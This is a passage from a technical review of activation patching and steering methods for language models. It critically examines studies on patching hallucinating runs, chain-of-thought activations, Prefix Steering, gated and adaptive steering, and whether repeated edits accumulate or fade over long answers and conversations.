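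The correction rate has controls, but the sample is small. At the best layer, 8 of 24 trials became correct, with a 95% interval of about 18% to 53%. The paper reports $p = 0.025$ against the unpatched baseline and $p = 0.056$ against patches from a different prompt. With the closest control, a patch from another wrong run of the same prompt, 3 of 24 outputs became correct. The same statistical test gives a $p$ of about 0.17 for 8 against 3. The paper also chose the best of 28 layers without correcting for multiple comparisons, and it calls the best-layer results exploratory.

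Repeated measurements of the same patch also differ. For correction at layer 20 and step 1, the paper reports 20.8%, 29.2% and 12.5% in three experiments. A table of controls gives 33.3% under the same label, but that may be the figure for layer 24. For corruption at layer 20 and step 1, the rate is 87.5% in one experiment and 58.3% in another. With 24 trials, each output changes the rate by about 4 percentage points, so differences of this size are not surprising.

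This matters for the paper's claim that correction takes sustained patching. Patching layer 20 at step 1 alone corrected 3 of 24 outputs (12.5%), while patching steps 1 to 4 corrected 8 of 24 (33.3%). But the single-step patch corrected 7 of 24 elsewhere in the study, so the trend could easily be noise.

Copying step by step also causes the misalignment from the cat and dog example. At step 1, the target run may already have written the start of "Yangon". The patch cannot remove that text, and inserts a vector computed from the start of "Naypyidaw" at the same position. If the two names have different numbers of tokens, later steps pair the middle of a name with a full stop, or a full stop with the start of the next sentence. A low correction rate could then mean that the right information failed to correct the model, or that the patch put it in the wrong place. The paper's limitations section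 also notes that the first different token changes the input to every later step, so the method measures the consequences of the split and not its cause.

At most, the data suggest that a matching patch sometimes corrects a wrong answer. They do not establish that corruption is easier than correction.

### Matching positions by role

In the cat and dog texts, matching by role would pair "cat" with "dog", "slept" with "slept" and full stop with full stop. The "old" in the source text would go unused. If the extra adjective were in the target text instead, it would have no partner. The researcher could skip the patch there or use an average over similar words, though averaging would lose whatever was specific to any one of them.

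Assigning roles is also hard while the target is still generating text. After "The light", whether "light" is a noun or an adjective depends on the next word, so software can't label it yet. Sentence ends and line breaks are easier to recognise, but patching only these leaves most tokens unedited.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) uses parts of speech in a more limited way. The paper studies chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The researchers test Qwen2.5-0.5B on 32 simple mathematical word problems. The source prompt contains a worked example with reasoning, while the example in the target prompt gives the answer without reasoning. Both examples use the phrase "The answer is", so the researchers can find where the answer begins in each run.

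Sequential activation patching takes the output of an attention head at a reasoning token and inserts it into the same head at a single position in the direct-answer run, where the model is about to write its answer. Despite its name, the method does not copy one step into another. The researchers repeat the patch for every head and every reasoning token, average the results within each part of speech (nouns, verbs, numbers and so on), and choose the three most effective heads for each. They then patch all the chosen heads together because no single head had a meaningful effect.

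They score only the first token of the answer. One measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the patched prediction and the one made after reasoning, which ranges from 0 for identical predictions to about 0.693. The other is based on a margin $M$, the score of the correct token minus the highest score of any other token. The recovered share of the margin is

$$\frac{M_{\text{patched}}-M_{\text{direct}}}{M_{\text{reasoning}}-M_{\text{direct}}}.$$

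A value of 1 means that the patch fully restores the margin that the model has after reasoning.

| Source of the patch | Average divergence | Average share of margin recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.387 | 0 |
| Reasoning about the same problem | 0.242 | 0.178 |
| Reasoning about a different problem | 0.259 | 0.096 |

Dura and colleagues conclude that the activations carry signals related to reasoning, based on their report that randomly generated vectors did not reproduce the improvement. However, the random vectors did not always do much worse on individual problems. On one addition problem, they brought the divergence to 0.281, compared with 0.266 for real activations. On another problem, the divergence was 0.188 with random vectors and 0.028 with real activations.

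Even if real activations clearly outperformed random vectors, that would show only that they work better than noise. A random vector may differ from real head outputs in ways unrelated to reasoning, such as size and structure. Patching from a different problem is a stricter test, and it reduced the divergence by about 88% as much as patching from the right problem did. Most of the reduction therefore doesn't depend on having worked through the right problem. It could come from some general aid to reasoning, as the paper suggests, or from something simpler, such as the expected format of an answer. Patching in activations from text of the same length and format but without reasoning would help separate these explanations.

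In a second experiment, the researchers set the chosen heads' outputs to zero while the model reasons. With all its heads intact, the model solves 21 of the 32 problems by reasoning. It solves none without the heads chosen by divergence, compared with 12 without randomly chosen heads. But it also solves only 4 without heads chosen using random vectors. When the model answers directly, it normally solves 10 problems, but only 4 without the heads chosen from real reasoning and 2 without those chosen using random vectors. The method may therefore be finding heads that are sensitive to any disturbance, a possibility that Dura and colleagues raise about their random-vector selection.

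The divergence measure is also limited because it compares each patched prediction with the model's own prediction after reasoning, and that reasoning led to a wrong answer on 11 of the 32 problems. A lower divergence can therefore mean a move towards a wrong answer. The scoring stops at the first answer token, so the study doesn't show how the patch affects the text that follows. The results support the claim that activations from reasoning text can shift a small model's next prediction, but not that the patch transfers the reasoning itself.

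### Running both prompts on the same generated tokens

The remaining method removes the difference between the generated texts. The software processes both prompts and lets the target run choose the first token. It then gives this token to both runs. The source run processes it without an edit, and the software copies the resulting vector at layer $L$ into the target run at the same token. The target run chooses the next token, both runs receive it, and the procedure repeats. At each step the patch is

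$$h^{\text{target}}_{L}(y_t)\leftarrow h_{L}(y_t\mid p_{\text{source}},\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

where $p_{\text{source}}$ is the source prompt and $y_1,\dots,y_t$ are the tokens that the patched target run has actually written.

In the example, suppose the target run has generated "The cat". The source run is then given the same words after its prompt about a dog. The two runs' vectors at "cat" differ because of the prompts, not because the words differ. If the target run adds an adjective, it appears in both texts, so the words still match.

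In the layers above the patch, the target run can still attend to its own prompt about a cat. If the model starts to write about a dog anyway, the newest token's vector probably already contained enough information from the source prompt by layer $L$ to override the target prompt. If it continues to write about a cat, the later layers may be getting the topic directly from the target prompt. Trying several layers would show roughly where the source prompt's influence starts to outweigh the target prompt's.

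This approach takes two forward passes per token instead of one. The source run also has to process text it might never have generated. After several sentences about a cat, a prompt about a dog may have little influence, and the source vectors may then reflect the conflict between the prompt and the later text. The researcher can check for this by recording the probability the source run assigns to each token it receives. If the probabilities become very low, the patched values are no longer a good guide to the source prompt's normal effect.

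The method also can't replace the design of the hallucination study, where the two prompts are identical and the runs differ only in the tokens they sampled. Giving both runs the same tokens would remove the misalignment, but it would also remove the difference that the researcher wanted to study, because the source run would compute exactly the same vectors as an unpatched target run.

A researcher who doesn't need free generation can fix the text in advance and feed it to the model after each prompt, using teacher forcing. Each run then takes one forward pass, and the researcher can patch every position of the fixed text at once. The measurement at each token is cleaner because the text no longer differs between runs, but it doesn't show what the model would have gone on to write.

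## Which tokens should be edited, and for how long?

A steering vector needs no source run, so a researcher can add it at one prompt token, every generated token, or any other set of positions. Early methods differed in which positions they edited. Activation Addition, introduced by Turner and colleagues in 2023, runs the model on two short contrasting texts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and adds the difference between their activations at the first few positions of the prompt. Inference-Time Intervention, published by Li and colleagues the same year, shifts the outputs of selected attention heads at every decoding step to make answers more truthful. Contrastive Activation Addition, by Rimsky and colleagues, adds a vector to the residual stream at all positions after the user's prompt.

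Editing throughout generation then became common practice, and Zhu and Zhu cite the last two methods as examples. But several papers from 2026 find that editing fewer tokens can produce much of the same change in behaviour and do less damage, although this depends on the task and on how researchers choose the strength of the edit.

### Why a strength suits only one choice of tokens

Steering has very different effects depending on whether it edits every prompt token, only the last prompt token, only the generated tokens, or all tokens, even when the model, vector, layer and strength are the same.

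The table shows how much the effects of these choices differ in the simplified attention head from the worked example, with the same prompt and edits of size 1. It gives the total shift at the newest position after the head's update, including any edit at that position. The last column gives the edit strength each choice would need to match all-token editing on pass 20.

| Tokens edited | Shift on pass 1 | Shift on pass 20 | Matching strength on pass 20 |
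|---|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 2 | 0.17 | 11.5 |
| Last prompt token only | 1.25 | 0.04 | 46 |
| Generated tokens only | 0 | 1.83 | 1.1 |
| All tokens | 2 | 2 | 1 |

No single strength makes editing only the last prompt token equivalent to editing every position. By pass 20, the last prompt token is one of 23 visible positions, so an edit there needs a strength of 46 to have the same influence as editing all of them. On pass 1, that strength would produce a shift of 57.5 instead of 2, and the model would probably write nonsense from the first token.

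The values in the last column also depend on prompt length. With a prompt of 100 tokens instead of four, they become 2.4, 238, 1.7 and 1. A strength that works for prompt-only edits on short questions may therefore be far too high for long documents.

A one-shot edit can work at a much lower strength than this calculation suggests, because it can also change the text the model generates. If the edit makes an answer begin with "Sorry", the model will probably go on to refuse even when little of the edit's influence remains in the cache. How much this helps depends on the behaviour, so no general formula converts the strength needed for one choice of tokens into the strength needed for another.

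Researchers have to search for the right steering strength again each time. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 concepts, mainly on Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat, raising the strength in 25 steps over a range that depended on the steering set-up. The strength at which a concept first appeared in the output varied between inputs, even with the edited positions fixed at all prompt tokens.

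Gao and colleagues also tried to predict the steering strength each input needs. For each input, they computed the difference between its activation with and without an instruction to express the concept. If this difference determined the required strength, inputs with similar differences should need similar strengths. In Gemma, they found almost no relationship, with a correlation of −0.034. They explain this by the other concepts present in each input. A steering vector built from many examples never points exactly in the ideal direction for any one input, and the deviation can help or hinder the target concept. Noisy measurement could also produce a correlation near zero, since a language model judged when each concept appeared.

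Strengths don't transfer between models either. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steer Gemma 2 2B with a strength of −35 against toxicity and 30 towards fear or sadness. For Llama 3.1 8B they use −4, 3 and 2.5 respectively, although every steering vector has length 1 and both models are edited at the 16th layer. Activations probably differ in size between the two models. Zhu and Zhu express the strength as a multiple of the average activation length at the edited layer. This makes strengths easier to compare between models, but it doesn't adjust for the number of edited tokens.

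### Can one edited token replace an instruction?

A written instruction appears once, in the prompt, and later tokens attend to it for the rest of the answer. Zhu and Zhu asked whether a brief edit could work in the same way. They began with a single attention head and compared adding one instruction token to the end of the prompt with editing the existing last token.

Suppose the last prompt token and the added token each have a weight of 1 before the head normalises its attention. The edit can replace the added token if it raises the last token's weight to 2 and changes that token's value to the average of the two tokens' values. The head then computes the same weighted sum and divides it by the same total weight, so its output is identical. Zhu and Zhu prove that such an edit exists if some direction in the residual stream changes the attention score without changing the value.

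The proof covers one head and one query, with every other representation held fixed. The edit can also depend on the prompt, unlike an ordinary steering vector. When the query changes, as it does at each new token, the edited attention output still matches the prompted one exactly only if the relevant attention scores keep the same relation to one another. Replacing a longer instruction or editing more tokens adds conditions. In OLMo 3 7B, the mismatch between edited and prompted attention outputs tended to grow with both instruction length and the number of edited tokens, over 100 examples. The proof gives a reason to try brief edits, but it doesn't establish that one edit will guide a whole answer.

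### Prefix Steering

Zhu and Zhu's method, Prefix Steering, edits activations at a fixed number of positions, starting with the last prompt token. A one-token edit therefore happens entirely during prefill, while a five-token edit also covers the first four generated tokens. Full steering starts at the same token but continues until the answer ends.

The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. In three of the five tasks, the edit is meant to make the model respond safely to harmful requests, express positive sentiment, or be polite. In the other two, the model solves a mathematics problem and must finish with its answer either inside a box command or in plain text.

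The study measured how much the edits harmed the model's performance, using accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, for the first three tasks and accuracy on the mathematics problems for the other two. Another language model judged whether each answer showed the target behaviour. The study compared one-token edits, five-token edits, full steering, a written instruction and the unedited model. It tested both ordinary addition and COAST, which rotates the activation to a chosen angle.

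The steering vectors are differences between average activations at the last prompt token. For each model, task and kind of edit, Zhu and Zhu used 50 separate examples to choose a layer and a strength. They tried nine layers, from 10% to 90% of the model's depth, and four strengths for addition: 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average activation length. For COAST, they tried five angles instead of strengths. They chose the combination that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unedited model's ability. They used the same layer for short and full edits.

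This procedure is fairer than giving every duration the same strength, but each strength is ten times the one before, so the best value for full steering could fall between two tested values, for example at 0.3. Also, with only fifty examples, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, enough to put a setting on the wrong side of the 80% limit.

Across the models and tasks, editing only one or five tokens often kept much of the control of full steering and preserved more of the model's ability. On OLMo 3 7B, extending the edit beyond a short prefix increased control modestly but reduced ability further. Full steering still gave more control in some cases, so a researcher who needs as much control as possible may have reason to keep editing.

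Written instructions also worked well for sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, but steering gave more control over safety and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that models already tend to box mathematical answers, which would make an instruction to box them easier to follow than an instruction to use plain text.

The formatting tasks provide the best evidence that a brief edit can have a lasting effect. The model could write up to 4,096 tokens, and the judge checked for the required format only in the final line, after the reasoning. An edit at the start still affected that line, whether through the cache or through the generated text.

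Every prefix in the study started at the last prompt token, so the results don't show whether five edits in the middle of an answer would work as well. The best place to edit may depend on the behaviour. In the tense and aspect study, edits worked best just before the verb. Zhu and Zhu tested whether edits could produce a behaviour, but not whether they could suppress one.

### Trading positions for strength

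The worked example's formula for replacing many edits with one stronger edit also applies to short prefixes. The strength that the single edit needs, $\beta^*$, is the original strength $\lambda$ times the total attention weight on the edited positions, divided by the weight on the one position that keeps its edit. If five positions have equal weights, one edit needs a strength of $5\lambda$. With unequal weights, the required strength depends on which position keeps its edit. If two edited positions receive one quarter and three quarters of the attention, an edit at the first alone needs a strength of $4\lambda$, while an edit at the second alone needs about $1.33\lambda$.

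The formula rests on a fixed-state assumption: the query and all representations before the edit stay constant, which they don't in a real answer. Even under this assumption, an edit that changes attention scores makes the match inexact. Zhu and Zhu show that the difference between the two outputs is then at most

$$\frac{|c|}{4}\left[d\,(|\lambda|+|\beta|)+(\lambda^2+\beta^2)\,\lVert W_V r\rVert\right].$$

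Here $\beta$ is set to $\beta^*$, $r$ is the steering vector, $c$ is the change in attention score from adding it once, and $d$ is the largest distance between any two of the original value vectors. The main concern is the sum of squared strengths, $\lambda^2+\beta^2$. Replacing five equally weighted edits of strength 0.1 takes one edit of strength 0.5, which makes the sum 0.26. Replacing 128 of them takes a strength of 12.8, which raises the sum to about 164. The bound describes only the worst case, but it suggests that a single edit becomes less reliable as it replaces more edits.

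### Fading and adaptive strengths

Instead of stopping suddenly, a researcher can reduce the strength over time. With $t=0$ at the last prompt token and starting strength $c_0$, Zhu and Zhu tested linear and exponential decay:

$$c_t=c_0\max\left(1-\frac{t}{K},\,0\right),\qquad c_t=c_0\,e^{-t/128}.$$

Linear decay reaches zero after $K$ tokens, while exponential decay only approaches it. At this rate, the exponential strength is still 37% of its starting value after 128 tokens. Over 512 positions, the exponential strengths add up to about 126 edits at full strength, compared with one or five for Prefix Steering. A much faster decay would be closer to a short prefix, so this comparison doesn't rule out gradual fading in general.

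They also tested two methods that adapt the strength to the current state. Dynamic Activation Composition compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without a strong edit. It then sets the strength to the divergence between the two distributions, up to a limit of 2, so it steers little when the edit would hardly change the prediction. Adaptive Activation Steering uses a small classifier to score, from 0 to 1, how strongly the activation already expresses the target. The version in this study sets the strength to 12 times one minus that score, so a score of 0.9 gives a strength of 1.2 and a score of 0.2 gives 9.6.

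On OLMo 3 7B, steering only the first token generally preserved more ability than the alternatives, while steering the first five gave more control but preserved less ability. Full steering and the fading or adaptive methods gave more control in several settings, but none consistently beat these short prefixes on both control and ability. A fixed cutoff is also easier to program, and it doesn't need a classifier or the extra forward passes that Dynamic Activation Composition requires.

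### Training a vector for prompt-only use

Zhu and Zhu apply ordinary steering vectors for a shorter time. Bao and colleagues instead train vectors for use on a few prompt tokens. They argue that steering the whole sequence can harm the output at any strength because it interferes with every step of generation.

Training adjusts the vector to raise the probability that the model assigns to a fixed response. After the first response token, a prompt-only vector can affect predictions only through the cache, so training favors a vector that works well through the cache. Training with edits at every token does not require this, because the vector can always act directly on the next prediction.

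Earlier methods train only the direction and leave the strength to a later search, which can require hundreds of sampled responses for each vector. Bao and colleagues train both together. This is delicate because the edit is the product of the strength $\alpha$ and the direction $v$. One training step changes the edit by

$$\Delta(\alpha v)=(\Delta\alpha)\,v+\alpha\,(\Delta v)+(\Delta\alpha)(\Delta v).$$

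If the first term is far larger than the second, training adjusts the strength but barely changes the direction, and the reverse happens if the second is far larger. They therefore asked how to keep all three terms at a moderate size as the model's width $n$ (the number of entries in its residual stream) increases.

Their analysis assumes the Adam optimiser, which rescales gradients so that the learning rate largely sets the size of each update. With Adam, the product of the two learning rates should stay constant as the width grows. Bao and colleagues make the rate for the direction proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ and the rate for the strength proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, and scale the starting values in the same way. Going from a width of 1,024 to 4,096 halves the typical entry of the starting direction and doubles the starting strength, so each entry of the edit keeps its typical size. The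 constants still require a search, but only once per layer of a model instead of once per vector.

AxBench tests whether an answer expresses a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and still follows the user's instruction. On this benchmark, prompt-only vectors with joint training outperformed traditional vectors that edit the full sequence. They also gave a better balance between general ability and resistance to adversarial attacks. In Qwen2.5-32B, they could remain effective in contexts of about 1,000 tokens, even though a few edited prompt tokens may receive a shrinking share of attention as the text grows.

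Zhu and Zhu got useful results from prompt edits without special training, so the training isn't always necessary. The two papers use different tasks and models, so it's hard to tell how much the training adds.

### Editing only where the text needs it

A fixed cutoff takes no account of what the model has written. Some tokens may already fit the target behaviour, and an answer may drift away from it long after the edits have stopped. Eshraghi and colleagues therefore use a gate, a rule that decides at each decoding step whether to apply the edit:

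$$h_t\leftarrow h_t+m_t\,\alpha\,v,\qquad m_t\in\{0,1\}.$$

Each gate has a budget, which is the share of generated tokens it may edit. All gates in the comparison use the same vector, layer and strength, so they differ only in which tokens they edit.

The steering vector comes from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes an activation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Eshraghi and colleagues select the ten features that are most elevated in texts with the target behaviour and combine their directions. They measure how well the current token fits the goal by the component of its activation along this vector, which they call the token's alignment. If the goal is to suppress the behaviour, they reverse the sign.

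Their simpler gate, Contrastive Feature Projection, edits a token whenever its alignment is below a threshold. They set the threshold on separate examples so that the gate uses its budget. The gate doesn't track earlier tokens' alignment, so it treats a poorly aligned token the same way whether or not the last ten tokens were on target.

The second gate, Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering, uses feedback from the text so far. It first expresses the alignment $s_t$ in standard deviations from its average, then computes the shortfall from a target level $s^*$ and a running average of past shortfalls:

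$$e_t=s^*-s_t,\qquad \bar e_t=(1-\rho)\,\bar e_{t-1}+\rho\,e_t.$$

The probability of editing the current token is then

$$p_t=p_0+\kappa_p e_t+\kappa_i\bar e_t,$$

cut off at 0 and 1. The constant $p_0$ sets the budget, $\kappa_p$ sets the response to the current token, and $\kappa_i$ sets the response to the recent past. The default settings are $\kappa_p=1$, $\kappa_i=0.2$, $\rho=0.2$ and $s^*=0.75$, which give the gate a memory of roughly five tokens.

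The next table applies these settings to five made-up alignments, with $p_0=0.1$ and a threshold of 0.5 for the memoryless gate. For simplicity, the edits don't change the alignments.

| Token | Alignment | Shortfall | Running average | Edit probability with feedback | Memoryless gate edits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | No |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.52 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.53 | Yes |
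| 4 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.54 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.13 | No |

The probability rises slightly while the shortfall lasts and stays a little higher just after it ends. At the default settings, memory has little effect. A permanent shortfall eventually raises the probability by 1.2 times the size of the shortfall. If the shortfall alternates with an equal surplus, the response to each is about 1.02 times its size.

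### When is the feedback stable?

Feedback can overshoot. If the gate responds too strongly to a shortfall, the next tokens may be too closely aligned, the gate may then stop editing, and the alignment may fall again. Eshraghi and colleagues study this with a linear model of how alignment changes:

$$s_{t+1}=\phi\,s_t+(1-\phi)\,b+g\,m_t+\text{noise}.$$

Here $\phi$ is the share of the current alignment that carries over to the next token, $b$ is the level without steering, and $g$ is the effect of one edit on the next token's alignment. With $a=\phi-g\kappa_p$, the average is sure to settle down if

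$$0\le a<1\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0\le g\kappa_i<\frac{(2-\rho)(1+a)}{\rho}.$$

For example, if $\phi=0.8$, $g=0.3$ and $b=0$, and the default settings are kept with $p_0=0.1$, then $a=0.5$ and $g\kappa_i=0.06$ is far below its limit of 13.5, so the feedback is stable. The average alignment settles at about 0.54, which is 0.21 below the target, and the gate edits about 36% of tokens. Without the memory term, the alignment would settle at 0.51 and the gate would edit 34%. If $\kappa_p$ were 7 instead of 1, $a$ would be −1.3, and each error would lead to one about 30% larger in the opposite direction. The real gate's edit probability must stay between 0 and 1, so it would swing between those two extremes instead of growing without limit.

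The condition applies only while the edit probability stays between 0 and 1, which may not be typical at the default settings. A change of one standard deviation in alignment is enough to move the probability from 0 to 1. If alignments during steering are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, at most about 38% of tokens have an edit probability between 0 and 1. For the rest, the gate behaves much like a threshold.

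The linear model also can't explain why one gate should work better than another, because its long-run average alignment depends only on the share of tokens that the gate edits. A random gate that edited 36% of tokens would reach the same 0.54. Eshraghi and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of tokens matters only because edits have different effects at different tokens, and they rely on experiments to compare the gates.

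Both gates measure alignment at the 16th layer before they edit it, and they edit no other layer. Earlier edits can therefore affect the next measurement only by changing the text, as with any hook at a single layer. So the constant $g$ averages over many edits that had no effect on the next measurement and some that changed a word.

### How the gates compare at the same budget

Eshraghi and colleagues tested both gates on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with the goals of reducing toxicity, expressing fear and expressing sadness. The alternatives included a random gate, two gates that edit where the model is uncertain about the next token, and one that edits where the autoencoder reproduces the activation well. Every gate edited a share of tokens within 4 percentage points of the budget.

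Their two gates changed the behaviour most in all six combinations of model and goal. At the smallest budgets, the change was two to three times as large as with the random or uncertainty-based gates. When the feedback gate edited about half of the tokens, it achieved 89% to 92% of the effect of full steering on the two emotions. The gates' effects became more similar at larger budgets, because gates that edit nearly every token make nearly the same edits.

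They also tested whether the edited model remained useful. Gemma answered 200 ordinary instructions with the edit meant to reduce toxicity, and two language models compared each answer with the one Gemma gave without the edit. The table gives the results at a budget of 50%. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and lower values usually indicate more fluent text.

| Tokens edited | Perplexity | Preferred by GPT-5 mini | Preferred by Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
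|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | – | – |
| Random half | 30.2 | 50.1% | 52.3% |
| Half, memoryless gate | 24.5 | 57.1% | 56.4% |
| Half, feedback gate | 23.9 | 56.2% | 55.6% |
| All | 41.2 | 43.2% | 44.9% |

Choosing the tokens by alignment clearly reduced the damage. Every method did worse for fear, though. At the same budget, the judges favoured the unedited model on average, preferring the memoryless gate's answers about 47% of the time and the feedback gate's 45% to 46%. This is unsurprising, since fear doesn't suit most answers to ordinary instructions.

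The evidence for memory is weaker than the evidence for choosing tokens by alignment. In a separate test on Gemma, Eshraghi and colleagues removed parts of the feedback gate and kept the budget at 50%. Editing with a constant probability reduced toxicity by 0.12. The reduction was 0.15 when the gate responded only to the running average, 0.21 when it responded only to the current token, and 0.24 when it used both. Most of the improvement over constant probability came from the current token. Adding the running average increased the reduction by 0.03, which is small compared with the variation between the three random seeds, and a t-test on the rounded figures gives a $p$ of about 0.14.

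Both gates add only about a millionth of the computation in a forward pass. The experiments used the same edit strength at every budget, which isolates the choice of tokens. But a random gate that edits one token in five might need a stronger edit than one that edits every token. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference would remain if each gate could use its own best strength, as each duration could in the Prefix Steering experiments.

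## Do repeated edits build up, fade or get corrected by the model?

A per-step edit can act hundreds of times in a long answer, and each application changes the cache. These changes could accumulate and move the model further from its normal behaviour as it writes. The growing text could instead dilute their effect, or the model could counteract the edit while the hook is still active.

The equal-attention head from the worked example gives rough numbers for the first two possibilities. The table shows how far the head's output shifts, in multiples of one edit, when the edits start at the last prompt token.

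| Tokens edited | Token 10, 4-token prompt | Token 1,000, 4-token prompt | Token 10, 1,000-token prompt | Token 1,000, 1,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Every 25th token | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Last prompt token only | 0.08 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

When the hook edits every token, most of the shift builds up by token 10 if the prompt is short, but with a long prompt the shift grows fiftyfold between token 10 and token 1,000. A single edit fades in both cases. If the hook edits every 25th token, the shift settles at about 4% of one edit once the text is much longer than the prompt.

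This calculation doesn't include any correction by the model. If the model does counteract a per-step edit, its output should be closer to normal at token 1,000 than at token 10, even though the hook adds the same vector each time. Dilution can't explain such a recovery, because the newest token still receives the full edit directly.

An edit's effect can also grow further through the generated text than through the cache. In the cache, the effect only moves up through the layers, so it stops when it reaches the last one. A generated token goes back in at the first layer and can carry the effect through all the layers again. For example, if an edit makes the model repeat a phrase, the repeated phrase makes another repetition more likely, and the number of layers doesn't limit how long this loop can continue.

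### Edits at paragraph breaks

The most detailed measurements come from Vitenko, who steers Qwen3-1.7B while it reasons about mathematics. The model often interrupts its solution to check earlier work, and the edit is meant to make it continue instead. At every paragraph break, about 36 times per answer, Vitenko adds a vector with the same norm as the current state. He counts a paragraph as doubt if its first sentence contains one of 13 English words or phrases, such as "Wait" or "Hmm".

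One test used 120 questions, mostly school mathematics, and grouped the paragraphs of each answer by position. The next table shows the share of paragraphs in each group that opened with doubt.

| Paragraph | No edit | Steering vector | Random vector of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| 6–10 | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| 11–15 | 39.0% | 0.3% | 41.5% |
| 16–20 | 40.7% | 0.0% | 42.9% |
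| 21–30 | 41.6% | 0.5% | 43.0% |
| 31–50 | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

The edit worked as well at the 50th paragraph as at the first. The random vector had little effect, so the result depends on the direction of the edit and not only on its size. Vitenko also found no sign of growing damage, since repetition fell during the steered answers and paragraph length stayed about the same.

This is good evidence against fading but weaker evidence about accumulation. Doubt was already at zero in the first five paragraphs, so a stronger effect later could not have lowered it further. Each paragraph also begins directly after a new edit, so the table mainly shows that new edits keep working, not how much the old ones still contribute. The last rows may be less representative because steering shortens answers and only the longer ones reach a 31st paragraph.

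The word list also misses doubt expressed in other languages. In a separate test on competition problems, the same model at full strength switched into Chinese in 37% of its answers. Some of the missing doubt could therefore have been written in Chinese, although the questions in the stability test were mostly much easier.

### Replaying the same text with and without the edits

Vitenko's second test measures the effect of the old edits directly. It uses 789 answers to hard questions that the model often gets wrong, all written with edits at every paragraph break. The answers total 1.93 million tokens, about 2,400 each. Vitenko ran each answer through the model twice under teacher forcing, once with the hook at the original positions and once without it, and compared the probability of every token in the two runs.

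Both runs contain the same text, so there is no text effect. About 1% of the tokens come directly after an edit, and only these can show a direct effect. Any difference at the other 99% must come through the cache.

Directly after an edit, the median ratio of a token's probability with the hook to its probability without it was 793. At that ratio, a token with a probability of 0.1% without the hook would have about 79% with it. At all other tokens, the median ratio was 1.00, and 99.1% of the ratios were between 0.8 and 1.2. Of these 1.9 million ratios, 30 were above 10.

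The cache effect was therefore very small for most tokens. The figures pool early and late tokens, but they are still hard to reconcile with strong accumulation. Even if every ratio outside the band came from the last tenth of the answers, about 91% of the ratios in that tenth would be inside the band.

But a small effect on most tokens can still matter for an answer. The remaining 0.9% amounts to about 17,000 tokens, or 22 per answer, which is almost as many as the edits themselves. Some of these could be points where the model chooses between two ways of solving the problem. The band is also fairly wide. If 25 tokens in a row each become 10% more likely, the whole passage becomes about 11 times as likely. Many tokens in a mathematical solution are also nearly certain given the text before them, so their probabilities would barely move even if the cache had a real influence on the harder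 choices.

The results also apply only to sparse edits, which covered 3% to 5% of tokens in the stability test and about 1% in the replay. If the model attends equally to every token, an effect too small to notice in the replay could be up to a hundred times larger when steering every token. Vitenko also raises this possibility, citing work in which edits at every token made the output incoherent after a few turns of conversation, perhaps because edited cache entries amplify one another.

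Even sparse edits can build up over the text. Vitenko reversed the steering vector on 400 other questions to make the model doubt more. At a quarter of full strength, this added about 25 doubt paragraphs to an answer that normally has about 29. At full strength, it added about 195, and 55% of the answers reached the token limit, compared with 0.75% without steering. Quadrupling the strength added about eight times as many doubt paragraphs, and the increase would probably have been larger without the token limit. A likely explanation is a loop in which each added paragraph ends in another break, where the hook adds the vector again.

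### Long conversations

Few studies appear to have directly measured whether the effects of edits accumulate when every token is steered. A version of the replay test could measure this by comparing edits at all positions with an edit at only the newest position, on the same text, and grouping the results by the number of earlier edits. Two studies of steering over many conversation turns offer indirect evidence, but their results don't separate the effects of the cache from those of the text.

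*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) steers Qwen3-8B towards five concepts from AxBench over 20 turns. The first turn is a question, and the other 19 are fixed follow-ups that make sense only in the context of the conversation. The main score is the share of replies that are fluent and express the concept.

| Method | First turn | Last turn |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's own steering method | 93% | 80% |
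| Contrastive Activation Addition | 36% | 10% |
| Linear-AcT, another steering method | 52% | 37% |
| Written instruction in the system prompt | 91% | 71% |

The paper attributes the fall for Contrastive Activation Addition to repetition loops. With the paper's own method, the share of replies that expressed the concept rose from 95% to 98%, so the steering did not fade. But by the last turn, at least 18% of replies expressed the concept without being fluent, up from at least 2% at the start. With the written instruction, replies remained fluent but gradually stopped following it. This is what one would expect if text dilutes an instruction while repeated edits keep their effect and slowly damage the output.

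A simpler explanation for part of the damage is that the researchers chose each method's settings on the first turn alone. A strength that is just tolerable for one reply may be too high for a conversation, where the model's earlier steered replies become part of its input. A few repetitive replies could cause more repetition even with no edits left in the cache.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steers Llama-3.3-70B and measures how far each reply lies along the steering direction and how often it repeats the same 4-gram, a sequence of four consecutive items such as words. With a method called SwFC, replies lay far along the direction, and their position stayed constant from turn to turn. But repetition rose from about 4% to 18% by turn 9 in conversations about dismissiveness, while it stayed below 5% in conversations about dishonesty.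 Two other methods moved replies much less far along the direction. In the dismissiveness conversations, repetition rose modestly with one of them and remained stable with the other.

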